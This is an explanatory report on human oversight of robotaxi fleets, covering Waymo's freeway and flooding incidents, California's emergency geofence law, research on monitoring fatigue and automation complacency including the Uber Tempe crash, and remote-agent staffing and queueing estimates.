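On November 5, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, on Interstate 280, a Waymo car tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were running a traffic break, in which police drive across the lanes to slow everyone behind them. An officer swerved in front of the car to slow it down, according to Potter in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

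The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on November 11, a decision that became public on November 17. The ban covers the company's permits for both commercial service and driverless testing, according to MyNewsLA's *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). A DMV spokesperson told KQED (*‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, 2026) that the cars posed an "imminent hazard" because they kept entering zones where people were working, even after the restrictions and corrections that followed the May entries.

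Waymo then stopped driverless freeway rides in all five areas where it had offered them: the Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). Rides on ordinary streets continued, and so did freeway tests with a specialist at the wheel. On November 18, Potter reported that the DMV had set no date for lifting the restriction. Waymo must first show that its cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards.

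Waymo called the episodes "largely isolated incidents" and said the Burlingame entry caused no injuries or collisions. The known entries are few for a fleet that drives millions of miles a week, but the DMV has the stronger argument, because the people working behind the cones depend on all traffic staying out and the same kind of failure had returned after a recall meant to fix it.

### Which entries could a person have prevented?

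| Date and place | Cars | Planned in advance? | What the cars did | Could someone have marked it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 11, Phoenix | 1 | Yes | Drove past ramp closure signs | Yes |
| April 19, Phoenix | 5 | Yes | Drove past ramp closure signs | Yes |
| May 18, Bay Area | 7 | Not stated | Drove between cones | Only if there was notice of the works |
| November 5, Burlingame | 3 | Not stated | Entered an active closure | Only if there was notice of the works |
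| November 6, San Francisco | 1 | A police action, not a closure | Tried to pass a traffic break | Very unlikely |

The six Phoenix entries are the clearest failures of route-watching. The closures were planned, so a person with the right notices could have removed the ramps from the cars' map before the trips began. The cars should have recognised the signs too, but with the ramps removed they would not have needed to. The five entries on April 19 are harder to excuse than the first, because Waymo had eight days to learn from that one. If nobody had looked into the April 11 entry by then, Waymo was slow to notice the problem, and a better map tool would not have helped.

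On May 18, the immediate problem was how the cars handled the cones. A notice might still have helped, although closing individual lanes on a map is difficult. The notice may list two lanes as closed between two exits, while the crew puts the first cone 300 metres earlier or closes a different lane. To be safe, Waymo could have kept its cars off the whole stretch for the night. Passengers would have had longer trips, but no car would have had to navigate the cones.

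The Burlingame entry matters most for judging the June measures, because the software and operational changes had been in place for more than four months. If the works were scheduled, Waymo either did not receive the notice or failed to act on it. If they were unscheduled, the cars failed to respond correctly to the closure when they reached it. The conditions for lifting the freeway restriction, as Potter describes them, concern what the cars can detect. The DMV should also ask how Waymo receives closure notices and how quickly it puts them on the map.

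Several cars drove into construction zones on each of three dates, which casts some doubt on Waymo's statement that it can quickly route the fleet away from a closure that one car has found. At Burlingame, the three cars may have been too close together for a warning to help. The first car also may not have detected that it had entered a closure, in which case the others would have received no warning. A useful safeguard would be an automatic alert when a car is on a stretch of freeway with no other traffic, or when its position falls inside a published work zone.

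Police may start a traffic break within minutes, and it moves along the road. Unless the highway patrol sends companies a live message, the car has to recognise the patrol vehicles and stay behind them.

### Flooded roads

On April 20, 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph limit. It correctly detected water that it might not be able to cross, but wrongly drove on after slowing down, according to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026).

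Waymo restricted its fleet the same day, using weather controls and map changes to keep its cars away from faster roads when and where the risk of flooding was higher. On April 24 the Safety Board decided to recall 3,791 vehicles. In May, NHTSA's *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026) described these limits as an interim remedy, with the final one still in development.

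This is the strongest case for having people watch the route. The restriction took less than a day, while Waymo took 29 days to begin installing new software after the May construction entries. A restriction also works even if nobody knows exactly why the software made its mistake. However, the fleet also loses roads that would have been safe, possibly for months.

Weather limits depend on good information about conditions. On December 25, 2025, Waymo briefly stopped rides in the Bay Area after a flash flood warning from the National Weather Service, according to Particle.news' *Waymo Pauses San Francisco Robotaxis During Flash Flood Warning, Resumes Service*. In Atlanta, an empty Waymo car encountered a flooded road during intense rain and stopped, and a crew took about an hour to reach and tow it. Waymo said the flooding had begun before the weather service issued any alerts, the website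 devtake reported.

The Atlanta car did better than the one on April 20 because it stopped, but passengers, had there been any, would have faced a long wait beside rising water. Official warnings cover large areas and can lag behind a sudden storm, so a company could also mark the underpasses and low crossings that flood regularly and close them as soon as heavy rain begins. Waymo's map changes may do something like this, though the recall report doesn't give the locations or the amount of rain that triggers a limit.

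### Emergency geofences in California

California's Assembly Bill 1777, which took effect on July 1, 2026, lets emergency officials declare avoidance areas by sending companies a message with a geofence, a boundary on a digital map. Assemblymember Ting wrote the law in response to incidents in San Francisco in which driverless cars got in firefighters' way and drove into crime scenes, according to his office (2024).

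When a company receives the message, it has two minutes to direct its fleet to leave or avoid the area. The law also requires a dedicated telephone line for emergency officials and a two-way voice link in each vehicle, so that a firefighter beside a car can talk to a remote worker. Companies must answer calls from emergency crews within 30 seconds, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*. California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited* reports that a company can lose its permit or face new limits on it if its vehicles violate a geofence.

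The two-minute limit applies to the company's instruction, so the cars may take longer to get out. A car at 25 mph covers about 1.3 kilometres in two minutes, so it could enter the area and reach the fire before the instruction arrives. Officials also need time to decide on a boundary and send it. For the first few minutes, the crew at the scene depends on the car to detect the fire engines and turn away, which Waymo says its cars can do from a distance.

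Two minutes leaves little time for discussion, so a company needs software that can apply most messages immediately. People are more useful for exceptions, such as when a passenger wants to get out inside the area or the only way out is past the fire hoses.

The law gives this power to emergency officials, but not to everyone with an interest in the road. San Diego's public transport agency objected to Waymo's expansion because it feared that stopped cars would block streets or trolley tracks, and argued that local governments should have a say in where the cars go. Huneycutt (2026), in *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A*, approved Waymo's updated safety plan in August. The letter set the objection aside as outside the review's scope, because the DMV is responsible for judging whether the cars are safe on the road. The DMV can now restrict a company's locations, speeds, weather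 conditions and fleet size, according to *New Calif. Law Gives Police a Way to Cite Autonomous Vehicles*, but this process is too slow to deal with a blocked track.

There is little evidence about the law's early results. The website Live in the Future describes about a dozen Waymo cars stuck in San Francisco gridlock on July 4 until their batteries died and tow trucks removed them, and presents this as proof that the law cannot work. The article's dates conflict, because it also places the event 17 days after the law took effect. It also treats two minutes as the deadline for cars to leave the area, but the law gives the company two minutes to direct them to leave.

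Even so, a car stuck in traffic cannot leave, however quickly it receives the instruction. When a holiday crowd is predictable, the company would do better to keep its cars away before the streets fill.

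## How well can people monitor machines that rarely need them?

Every fleet oversight job requires attention, which fades when little happens. People also stop checking a machine that is usually right, and they need time to understand a scene they join late.

### Long quiet shifts

Psychologists have known since the 1940s that people are poor at watching for rare events. Norman Mackworth, who studied the problem for Britain's Royal Air Force, asked people to watch a pointer step around a blank dial for two hours and report its occasional double steps. They missed roughly 15% of them in the first half hour and about a quarter after that.

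Military drone crews have the same problem. *Driving drones can be a drag* (Chu, 2012) describes how operators of the US Air Force's Predator spent most of their shifts, which could last 12 hours, watching and waiting while automation flew the aircraft.

Bored people also look for something else to do. *Human-Centered Design and Evaluation of a Workplace for the Remote Assistance* (Schrank, Walocha and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a train controller at Bad Aibling, Germany, who was playing a game on a phone when two trains collided on a single track, killing twelve people.

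Overreliance, which researchers also call automation complacency, is a different problem. A person checks a machine less because it has usually been right, and this can happen in the first minutes of a shift, when the person is fully rested. The problem gets worse as machines become more reliable. Suppose a machine fails ten times in 1,000 hours and its monitor catches 90% of the failures, so one gets through. If the machine improves to one failure in 1,000 hours but the monitor now catches only half, an average of 0.5 gets through, so a tenfold drop in failures only halves the number that are missed.

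### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the evening of March 18, 2018, a Volvo SUV that Uber was testing in Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The automated driving system was controlling the car while an operator sat in the driver's seat. This account comes from the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

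The operator had to watch the road and take over when necessary. Uber trained its operators to keep their hands hovering over the wheel and a foot over the brake. They also used a tablet to tag unusual events, which took one or two touches while the car was moving.

An account belonging to the operator was streaming a television show throughout the trip. The operator looked down towards the bottom of the centre console for nearly 11 of the 31.5 minutes that the car was moving on public roads, or 34% of the time. In the almost three minutes before the crash, the operator looked down 23 times.

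| Time before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 19 min 25 s | The system warned that it was disengaging, and the operator took control three seconds later |
| 6 s | The operator looked down |
| 5.6 s | The software detected the woman, but it never classified her as a pedestrian |
| 1.2 s | The software determined that a collision was imminent; by design, it did not brake hard |
| About 1 s | The operator looked up |
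| 0.2 s | An alarm sounded |
| 0.02 s | The operator began to steer |

The operator responded within three seconds when the system gave a warning, but missed the failure that came without one. The car travelled about 100 metres during the operator's last look down, which lasted five seconds. The woman was 107 metres ahead when the software detected her, and the operator had a clear line of sight. A driver who took 1.5 seconds to react and then braked hard could have stopped in about 60 metres. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity.

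The NTSB called the operator's prolonged distraction in the Uber crash a typical effect of automation complacency. The operator had already completed the route 73 times with the system driving. The NTSB ruled out fatigue as a factor. Uber required a break after 4.5 hours of driving, but the operator had been driving for only about 45 minutes, so even a much stricter schedule would not have helped.

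Until the autumn of 2017, Uber put two people in each test car. One watched the road from the driver's seat, and the other used a laptop to monitor the car's path and record events. Uber then gave both jobs to the driver, reasoning that a new tablet had made recording simple. This allowed it to run more cars, but Uber overlooked that a second person could also notice when the driver was distracted. A second person would almost certainly have noticed a television show playing in the car before the crash. After the crash, Uber went back to two people and made the second one a backup monitor.

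Uber's supervision was weak too. Every car had a camera facing the operator, but managers seldom checked the video unless someone had reported a problem. Even so, between April 2017 and February 2018 they found 18 operators breaking the ban on phones. Uber fired nine and retrained nine. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed this operator's video, and the company had given the operator a performance reward a few months earlier.

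Regular checks would not have taken long. The operator was looking down 34% of the time, so ten random stills from the moving part of the trip would have had about a 98% chance of showing this at least once. One such still would have given a manager reason to watch more, though it would not have proved phone use, because operators also had to look at the tablet.

The NTSB found that the probable cause of the crash was the operator's failure to monitor the road. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, ineffective oversight and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors.

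### Three levels of situation awareness

Remote assistance agents have to understand an unfamiliar road quickly, though they don't have to watch one for hours. In Mica Endsley's 1995 model, situation awareness has three levels: perception, comprehension and projection (predicting what will happen next). Each level depends on the one before.

The school bus request in Austin shows how the levels work. Perception meant seeing a large vehicle in the opposite lanes, flashing red lights and two extended stop arms. Comprehension meant recognising that this was a school bus loading, and that the law required the car to stay put even though others were driving past. Projection meant expecting a child to step into the road. The agent could have answered "No" after missing the stop arms or after seeing them and misunderstanding the scene, and a sharper picture would help only with the first mistake.

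Distance makes every level harder, because the agent depends on cameras and a network. Schrank and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which people who watched through video were poor at identifying objects and keeping their bearings. *Updating our understanding of situation awareness in relation to remote operators* (Mutzenich, Durant and colleagues, 2021) argues that the usual classifications of driving automation ignore the particular difficulties of people outside the vehicle.

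### How long one request takes

Schrank and colleagues built a remote assistance workstation with seven screens at the German Aerospace Center and tested it with 34 people aged 23 to 31. All had the engineering qualifications that German law requires for the job, but most had never used a highly automated vehicle.

Each participant handled three kinds of simulated request. In one, the car had stopped at a puddle that reflected nearby buildings, and the participant had to give the car permission to continue. In another, a parked vehicle blocked the lane, and the participant plotted a path around it. In the third, the road was closed, and the participant chose a new route.

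Participants did each task alone and then again while doing a memory task, which stood in for other work such as a second vehicle's request. They heard a digit every five seconds and had to tell whether it matched the previous digit (easier version) or the one before that (harder version). Participants accepted requests in about six to eight seconds in every condition. The table gives the average time from acceptance to completion, along with self-ratings averaged over the three kinds of request.

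| Measure | No memory task | Easier version | Harder version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear the car to drive on | 33 s | 29 s | 34 s |
| Plot a path around a parked vehicle | 51 s | 47 s | 54 s |
| Choose a new route | 46 s | 45 s | 54 s |
| Situation awareness (−5 to 13) | 7.6 | 7.1 | 6.0 |
| Workload (1 to 21) | 6.5 | 8.7 | 10.3 |

The harder memory task added about seven seconds compared with the easier one. It did not add a statistically significant amount compared with no memory task, but everyone did the trials without a memory task first. Practice probably made the later trials faster and hid some of the delay caused by the distraction.

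Schrank and colleagues concluded that participants were aware enough to do the job. The evidence is fairly weak, because the experiment measured speed and how aware participants felt, but not whether they had understood the scene. The requests were also routine, and participants had practised them.

Their practical advice is more convincing. They suggest having a different worker communicate with passengers so that agents can concentrate on the vehicle. Tesla's operators can handle both tasks.

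### Watching many machines

*Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) answers "Yes!" The evidence comes from a military exercise at Fort Campbell in November 2021, part of a programme run by DARPA, the US defence research agency. Two trained commanders worked in shifts, each supervising a mixed swarm of ground robots and drones alone through a virtual reality headset.

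The commander assigned tasks rather than driving the robots, a job Oregon State University compared to a quarterback choosing a play. A commander might order a survey of a building, and software would pick suitable robots and send them there. The robots planned their own paths and could swap places when a drone's battery ran low.

An algorithm estimated the commanders' workload from sensors on their bodies. The estimates often crossed the overload threshold, but only 3.2% of the 12,181 usable estimates were above it. If the estimates were evenly spaced, that would be about two minutes in every hour. The commanders still completed their missions.

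Two minutes of overload an hour matter most if they come just as several robots get into trouble, because the commander then has the least attention to give when it is most useful. Losing a robot was also tolerable in this exercise, since most models cost a few thousand dollars and none carried passengers. The exercise is good evidence that one person can direct 100 robots, but it doesn't show that the person can notice when any one of them makes a mistake.

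People seem to lose track of individual machines at much smaller numbers. *FleetScape* (Xu, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) tested a mixed-reality display that showed drones over a miniature model of the site. Six professional pilots supervised simulated building inspections with up to 15 drones. The researchers paused the task and asked the pilots about the scene, rather than relying only on how aware the pilots felt. The pilots kept track of five to ten drones. With more, they stopped following the fleet and reacted to problems as they came up. Six pilots are too few to set a general limit, and the number would probably differ for cars in traffic.

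The number of machines can also change during a shift. In *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026) showed 34 people seven-second clips of simulated drones in four colours. One drone vanished in each clip, and participants reported its colour and rated their workload from 1 to 7. The first 16 participants saw 4 to 20 drones, and the number stayed the same or changed by two between clips. The other 18 saw 8 to 24, with changes of up to 16.

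Adding or removing two drones had little effect on accuracy. But after a small reduction, people often rated their workload higher than when the number had stayed the same, as if some of the earlier effort carried over. Adding eight drones at once lowered accuracy in every comparison, and removing eight raised it.

Hunt and colleagues predicted that larger jumps would have larger effects on workload ratings, but the effects shrank instead. They attribute this to a mental "reset" and count the prediction as supported, which is a generous reading of the result. The accuracy results are more useful. A monitor who suddenly takes over eight more machines when a colleague goes off duty may miss more for a while, so it would be sensible to hand the machines over a few at a time.

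### Cummings's lessons from drones

Missy Cummings, a robotics professor at George Mason University and former US Navy fighter pilot, studied drone crews as a doctoral student, sitting beside them in their trailers. In a 2026 article for the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum, she argues that robotaxi companies are repeating the military's early mistakes with drones. Axios' *What self-driving cars can learn from military drones* (2026) sets out her argument under five headings: delay, confusing controls, workload, training and contingency plans.

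Cummings describes a Waymo agent who told a car to turn left because the traffic light still looked yellow on the delayed video, although it had already turned red. To shorten the delay, Cummings would like Waymo to move its agents closer than the Philippines, but by Waymo's figures this would save only about a tenth of a second each way. Stopping the car from acting on an answer about a traffic light once the light has changed would be better.

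The argument about controls is stronger. In one military case, operators shut down a drone's engine when they meant to launch a missile. Some companies now steer automated shuttle buses with video game controllers, which can leave the operator unsure what mode the vehicle is in. Cummings thinks this kind of confusion contributed to a recent shuttle crash in Orlando. In Physics Today's *Q&A* (2026), Cummings recalls the same uncertainty from military aviation: "You're not sure who's in control". The risk is greatest where one worker can both advise and drive, as at Tesla, because a worker who can only answer questions has fewer modes to confuse.

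Drone operators could also be bored for hours and then overwhelmed when several aircraft needed them at once. Cummings expects the same to happen to robotaxi staff in an emergency. Training was also a problem, and the military changed it after learning what skills remote operators needed. A drone that loses contact may fly to a safe area or land by itself. Cummings contrasts this with the power cut in San Francisco, which suggested that robotaxis were poorly prepared for emergencies.

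### Does answering requests solve the problem?

The companies reply that their agents do a different job. Waymo's agents only answer requests, so they do not have to keep watch for long periods as a drone crew or a test driver does.

Having vehicles request help is a good way to reduce boredom. Each request alerts the agent that something needs attention and identifies the vehicle. In Tempe, the operator who missed the pedestrian had responded to the car's warning within three seconds. A company can also keep its agents reasonably busy by giving each of them requests from many vehicles.

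The agent joins each scene without having seen what led up to it. A driver who has been on a street for a minute has seen the bus slow down, its lights start flashing and its doors open, while an agent may see only a stationary bus with cars going past. Shi and colleagues treat observing and assessing the vehicle's data as a prerequisite for assistance, and that takes time. In the German experiment, even clearing a car to drive past a puddle took about half a minute after the participant accepted the request, although part of that time was spent working through the interface.

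Waymo says its exchanges take only seconds. Its agents may be faster than the German participants because they have far more practice and because answering a yes-or-no question takes fewer steps than plotting a path. But some agents may also be answering before they fully understand the scene. Outsiders could check this only if Waymo published how response times relate to mistakes, since an average time would not show whether faster answers are more often wrong.

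Agents who only answer requests can also rely too much on the car. An agent who approves a car's plan hundreds of times without a problem may start approving plans after a glance. The companies have also said publicly that their vehicles will reject unsafe advice, and an agent who believes this has less reason to check carefully. But the car requests help because its software has low confidence, so the agent and the software may each be relying on the other to catch a mistake.

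### Which design measures help?

*Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring* (Wang, Xing and colleagues, 2026) tested whether touch could help people monitor vehicles. Eighteen postgraduate students and research staff at Cranfield University in England monitored a simulated car with eight vehicles around it and a simulated drone with 14 other drones around it at three heights. After about ten seconds, a tone sounded and up to three of the surrounding vehicles or drones closed in. The participant then reported how many had approached, from where and in what order.

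Participants monitored a car and a drone in three conditions: with camera views on screens, with a vibrating vest while the screens were off, and with both. For the car, the spot that vibrated on the wearer's back showed the hazard's direction, even if the hazard was ahead. For the drone, the front of the vest also signalled whether the hazard was above or below. Participants learned this code beforehand and completed three trials in each condition with each vehicle. They rated their awareness lower and their workload higher with the drone than with the car.

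The vest raised self-rated awareness. For the car, the average score was 21.3 with screens alone, 23.7 with the vest alone and 25.5 with both. For the drone, it was 16.0 with screens alone and 21.5 with the vest, with or without screens. Across both vehicles, adding the vest to the screens raised awareness scores by about 0.8 standard deviations, which researchers usually call a large effect. Workload ratings did not change significantly, though the experiment was too small to rule out a modest increase.

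People with no picture felt more aware than people watching the cameras, which is a reason for caution. The vest gave them the direction of each hazard, which they had to report, but not what the hazard was. Wang and colleagues note that this kind of questionnaire seems to track confidence more closely than actual knowledge. The trials were also far too short to test attention over a shift. In practice, the vest could point only to hazards the vehicle had detected, so it would not help with many unreported failures.

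The evidence for other measures varies widely.

| Measure | Size of the effect | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Vibration added to screens (Wang and colleagues) | About 0.8 standard deviations in self-rated awareness | Works only for hazards the system detects |
| No demanding second task (Schrank and colleagues) | 1.7 points more awareness, 3.7 points less workload | Self-ratings on routine requests |
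| Earlier alarm (NTSB) | In Volvo's simulation of Tempe, a warning 2.5 s before impact; Uber's came at 0.2 s | The operator still has to react |
| Automatic braking (NTSB) | Avoided the crash in 17 of 20 simulated versions of Tempe | Volvo's own simulation, which assumed ideal sensors |
| Regular breaks (Mackworth) | Half-hour rests between half-hour watches largely prevented the decline | A simple laboratory task |

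The braking result is the most impressive because automatic braking does not depend on anyone paying attention. Volvo's braking system was already in the car, but Uber had it switch off whenever the automated driving system was engaged, partly because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. After the crash, Uber fixed the interference and left Volvo's braking on during automated driving.

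Some indirect evidence suggests that explanations could help remote agents. Wang and colleagues cite research in which explanations improved drivers' understanding as they took over from automation, and another study in which two-stage warnings left drivers more aware and less stressed than a single alert did. Both involved people in a driver's seat, who already had some sense of the road, so the benefit for a remote agent could be larger or smaller.

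Replaying the last ten seconds of video when a request arrives would show agents what led up to it, but the case for doing this still rests on reasoning rather than tests. The replay would also delay the reply by ten seconds, or five if played at double speed. Robotaxi companies could test the idea cheaply with recordings they already have, by showing agents old requests with and without the replay and counting the wrong answers.

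## How many people does a fleet need?

Waymo had about 70 agents on duty in February 2026 for just over 3,000 robotaxis, or about 43 vehicles per agent if every car was in service. The true figure was lower because some cars are always at the depot. If a third of the fleet was charging or under repair, each agent served about 29 vehicles.

In its letter to Senator Markey, Waymo gave both numbers but listed its ratio of operators to vehicles as confidential. Two weeks later, its representatives declined to tell San Francisco's supervisors the ratio, according to SFCTA, the local transportation authority. Waymo may be protecting the figures for particular cities and hours, which would be more useful than a worldwide average.

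*4 Million Trips Per Month?* (Herger, 2026) reported that by September Waymo was running a commercial service in 13 metropolitan areas but keeping its fleet sizes private. Waymo's June recall covered 3,871 vehicles. With the same 70 agents, that would be about 55 vehicles per agent, but Waymo may have hired more as it grew.

### What the ratios count

Pony.ai, a Chinese robotaxi company, announced in 2025 that it had reached 20 vehicles per remote operator and was aiming for 30 by the end of the year. It has described this ratio as the number of vehicles one assistant can monitor, while Waymo's 43 is its whole fleet, including parked cars, divided by the number of people on duty. Human Progress, a website that reposted an investment newsletter's comparison, presents Waymo's figure as a clear lead, although the two ratios aren't directly comparable.

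Pony.ai's chief technology officer, Tiancheng Lou, has since said only that the ratios for remote assistance and ground support have "improved significantly" (*Second Quarter 2026 Earnings Conference Call*, 2026). The company had 2,768 robotaxis on September 30, according to its third-quarter results, *内幕消息 截至2026年9月30日止季度的未经审计财务业绩* (2026). If all of them were in service, it would need about 138 assistants on duty at 20 vehicles per assistant, or 92 at 30.

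A staffing ratio for Baidu, which runs the Apollo Go robotaxis, would not be directly comparable with Waymo's because the remote staff do a different job. Bryant Walker Smith explains in *Comparing Robotaxis*, his account of rides in Wuhan and San Francisco in early 2025, that Baidu's remote staff steer, brake and accelerate a car that needs help. Sixth Tone describes safety operators in Wuhan who also observe how cars perform before the cars enter service. Someone driving one car remotely cannot help another until the drive is over, so Baidu might need more staff per car than Waymo even if both companies' cars needed help equally often.

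| Fleet | Machines per person | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo robotaxis, February 2026 | About 43 | The whole fleet divided by the agents on duty, who answer requests |
| Pony.ai robotaxis, 2025 | 20, with a goal of 30 | Vehicles one remote assistant can monitor |
| Chinese trial guidelines, 2023 | 3 at most | Vehicles per remote safety operator |
| Haul trucks at one mine | 25 on average | Trucks one control room operator looks after, with a builder's help |
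| Military robot exercise, 2021 | 100 | Robots to which one commander assigned tasks |

### The missing number

To judge whether 43 vehicles per agent is safe, an outsider would need to know how often the vehicles need help and how long each answer takes. All seven US companies would not tell Senator Edward J. Markey's office how often their vehicles need help.

Five companies explained why they left the number out, while Motional and Zoox did not. Aurora wrote that the frequency varies and that details of its operations are proprietary. May Mobility argued that its rate changes constantly as the technology improves and that companies have no standard way of counting, so published figures could mislead people. Nuro cited security, privacy and commercial secrets, and Tesla cited trade secrets. Waymo wrote that the figures would reveal its engineering progress and expansion plans to competitors.

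May Mobility has the best argument, but each company could have given its figures with its own definition. Waymo certainly has the figures, because it tracks requests by city and time of day to plan its staffing. It also wrote that its cars' requests per mile have fallen, but did not say from what level.

The published numbers do limit how many requests agents could have answered. Seventy agents on duty at all times provide 11,760 hours of work a week. Waymo was giving about 400,000 paid trips a week, so agents had about 1.8 minutes available per trip. If an answer takes 30 seconds, they could have answered an average of at most 3.5 requests per trip.

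This supports Human Progress's argument that Waymo's cars are not remote-controlled, since nobody could drive a whole taxi trip in 1.8 minutes. It is much weaker evidence about how often the cars need help. The ratio would be the same whether an agent answered three requests per trip or one request every twenty trips.

### Fan-out

Researchers who study people controlling several robots use a measure called fan-out, which is the number of machines one person can serve. Xu and colleagues describe it as an estimate based on how long a machine stays active and how long each interaction takes. One common version is:

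Fan-out = (time a machine runs unaided ÷ time per interaction) + 1

Suppose a robotaxi drives for 42 minutes between requests, and each request takes an agent one minute. After helping one car, the agent can help 42 others before the first needs help again, so the fan-out is 43.

A car that drove for only seven minutes between requests would also have a fan-out of 43 if each answer took ten seconds. A company can therefore raise its ratio of cars to agents by building cars that need less help or by getting agents to answer faster. Only the first is clearly an improvement, because agents who spend less time looking at each scene may make more mistakes.

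The interaction time has to include everything that keeps the agent from helping another car, such as reading the scene and watching until a manoeuvre is over. If these tasks raise it from one minute to two, the fan-out in the example falls from 43 to 22.

Fan-out does not apply well to people who watch continuously. A remote safety operator who must notice unreported failures cannot treat a car as "unaided" just because it has not sent a request.

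Fan-out is also an upper limit, because it assumes that two cars never need help at the same time. In practice, requests sometimes overlap, and some cars have to wait.

### Why a queue needs spare agents

The request rates and answer times in the rest of this example are invented. A fleet has 3,000 vehicles in service. Each makes one request an hour, and each request takes an agent one minute to answer. The fleet therefore makes 50 requests a minute, which keeps 50 agents busy on average.

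Fifty agents would not be enough. Some minutes bring 60 requests and others 40, and agents who sit idle in a quiet minute cannot save that time for a busy one, so the line would keep growing. The company needs spare agents, even though most of the spare ones will have nothing to do at any given moment.

A formula that the Danish engineer A. K. Erlang developed for telephone exchanges gives the chance that a request has to wait. If *a* is the average number of busy agents and *c* is the number on duty, then:

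Chance of waiting = *W* ÷ (*S* + *W*)

Here *W* is (*aᶜ* ÷ *c*!) × *c* ÷ (*c* − *a*), and *S* is the sum of *aᵏ* ÷ *k*! for every whole number *k* from 0 to *c* − 1. For requests that wait, the average delay is the time per request divided by (*c* − *a*).

| Agents on duty | Vehicles per agent | Requests that wait | Average delay for those that wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51 | 59 | 84% | 60 s |
| 55 | 55 | 38% | 12 s |
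| 60 | 50 | 12% | 6 s |
| 70 | 43 | 0.5% | 3 s |

The first few spare agents make the most difference. Going from 51 agents to 55 cuts the share of requests that wait by more than half, and with 70 agents hardly any wait. At these invented rates, Waymo's one agent per 43 vehicles would be more than enough on an ordinary day.

Large fleets also need proportionally fewer spare agents, because busy moments in one part of the fleet coincide with quiet ones elsewhere. A fleet of 300 of the same cars would keep five agents busy on average, but it would need 12 on duty to keep waits about as rare as they are with 70 agents for 3,000 cars. That is 25 vehicles per agent instead of 43. A small company's low ratio may therefore reflect only its size, not the quality of its cars. Waymo loses some of this advantage because its software sends each request only to an agent certified for that type, which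 in effect divides the 70 agents into smaller pools.

If requests double to 100 a minute, 70 agents can answer only 70 of them, so the backlog at first grows by about 30 a minute. Growth then slows because a car that is already waiting does not make another request. The backlog levels off when about 900 cars, nearly a third of the fleet, are waiting or getting help. By then, a car making a new request waits about 12 minutes for an agent. After requests return to normal, the agents need about half an hour to catch up.

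Erlang's formula assumes that requests arrive at a steady average rate, that any agent can answer any request, that agents take requests in order, and that most answers are short while a few take much longer. Its most important assumption is that requests are independent, meaning that a request from one car doesn't make a request from another more likely.

If requests arrived independently at an average of 50 a minute, a minute with at least 100 would happen by chance about once in 6,000 years. In practice, a storm, a parade or a power cut can make hundreds of cars request help with the same problem at once.

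### From 70 seats to 294 people

Keeping one agent on duty around the clock takes several people. A week has 168 hours, so keeping 70 agents on duty takes 11,760 hours of work a week. If each person works 40 hours, that requires 294 people, without allowing for leave or illness.

Breaks increase the number of employees needed. At May Mobility, an agent actively works for 6 hours 55 minutes of a 7-hour-45-minute shift. At that rate, keeping 70 people at their screens would take about 329 employees. If leave, sickness and training took up another 15% of paid time, a figure chosen for illustration, the total would rise to about 388.

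The 3,000-car fleet would then have 43 vehicles per agent on duty but fewer than eight per agent employed. Both ratios are correct, and a company can report whichever one suits its audience better.

Aurora's schedule gives a similar result. Its specialists work 12-hour shifts, three in one week and four in the next, for an average of 42 hours a week. Staffing one seat around the clock therefore takes four people, and 70 seats take 280, again without allowing for leave. A fleet can manage with fewer if demand drops at night and it schedules fewer people then.

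These totals leave out most of the other workers. Waymo wrote that the staff supporting its fleet also includes mechanics, depot workers and the people who collect stranded cars, and that remote agents are a relatively small share of that staff.

### The San Francisco blackout

On Saturday, December 20, 2025, a fire at a PG&E substation cut power to about 30% of San Francisco. Traffic lights went dark along major roads, police directed traffic by hand, and the city's emergency managers advised residents to stay home.

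Waymo designs its cars to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. A car could do this by itself, but it sometimes sent an agent a request to confirm that this was the safest choice. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* says that the company added this check as a precaution early in its service, and that the check had worked in smaller power cuts.

Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals that day, but too many sent confirmation requests at once, which created a backlog. Some cars waited for a response on streets that were already jammed, making the congestion worse.

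SFCTA counts more than 1,500 Waymo cars that stalled at dark intersections or in traffic lanes. Even if each stalled only once, that is about one stall for every five dark signals crossed, though some of the cars may have been stuck in traffic. Waymo later declined to tell the city how long its stopped cars had blocked the roads, so the total could include brief stops.

At least three of the stalled cars directly hindered emergency crews. They delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the blackout.

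Emergency crews also had trouble reaching Waymo to tell it which cars were in their way. The company told the city that the surge in requests had delayed both help for the cars and answers on its hotline for first responders. City officials said that in one case Waymo took almost an hour to respond.

Waymo eventually paused its service in the area, told its cars to pull over and park, and returned them to its depots in waves. People had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times, and the city's emergency crews moved at least two of them.

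Retrieval crews are a separate bottleneck. If Waymo had ten crews and each car took 45 minutes, including the drive through gridlock (both figures are hypothetical), retrieving 63 cars would have taken more than four and a half hours. Adding remote agents would not have shortened that time.

In the invented fleet, a blackout can overwhelm a pool of agents that is usually large enough. Suppose 1,000 cars ask for confirmation at about the same time, while the usual 50 requests a minute continue. The 70 agents can give only 20 extra answers a minute, so they need 50 minutes to catch up. A car that has received its answer may also drive two blocks to another dark traffic light and ask again.

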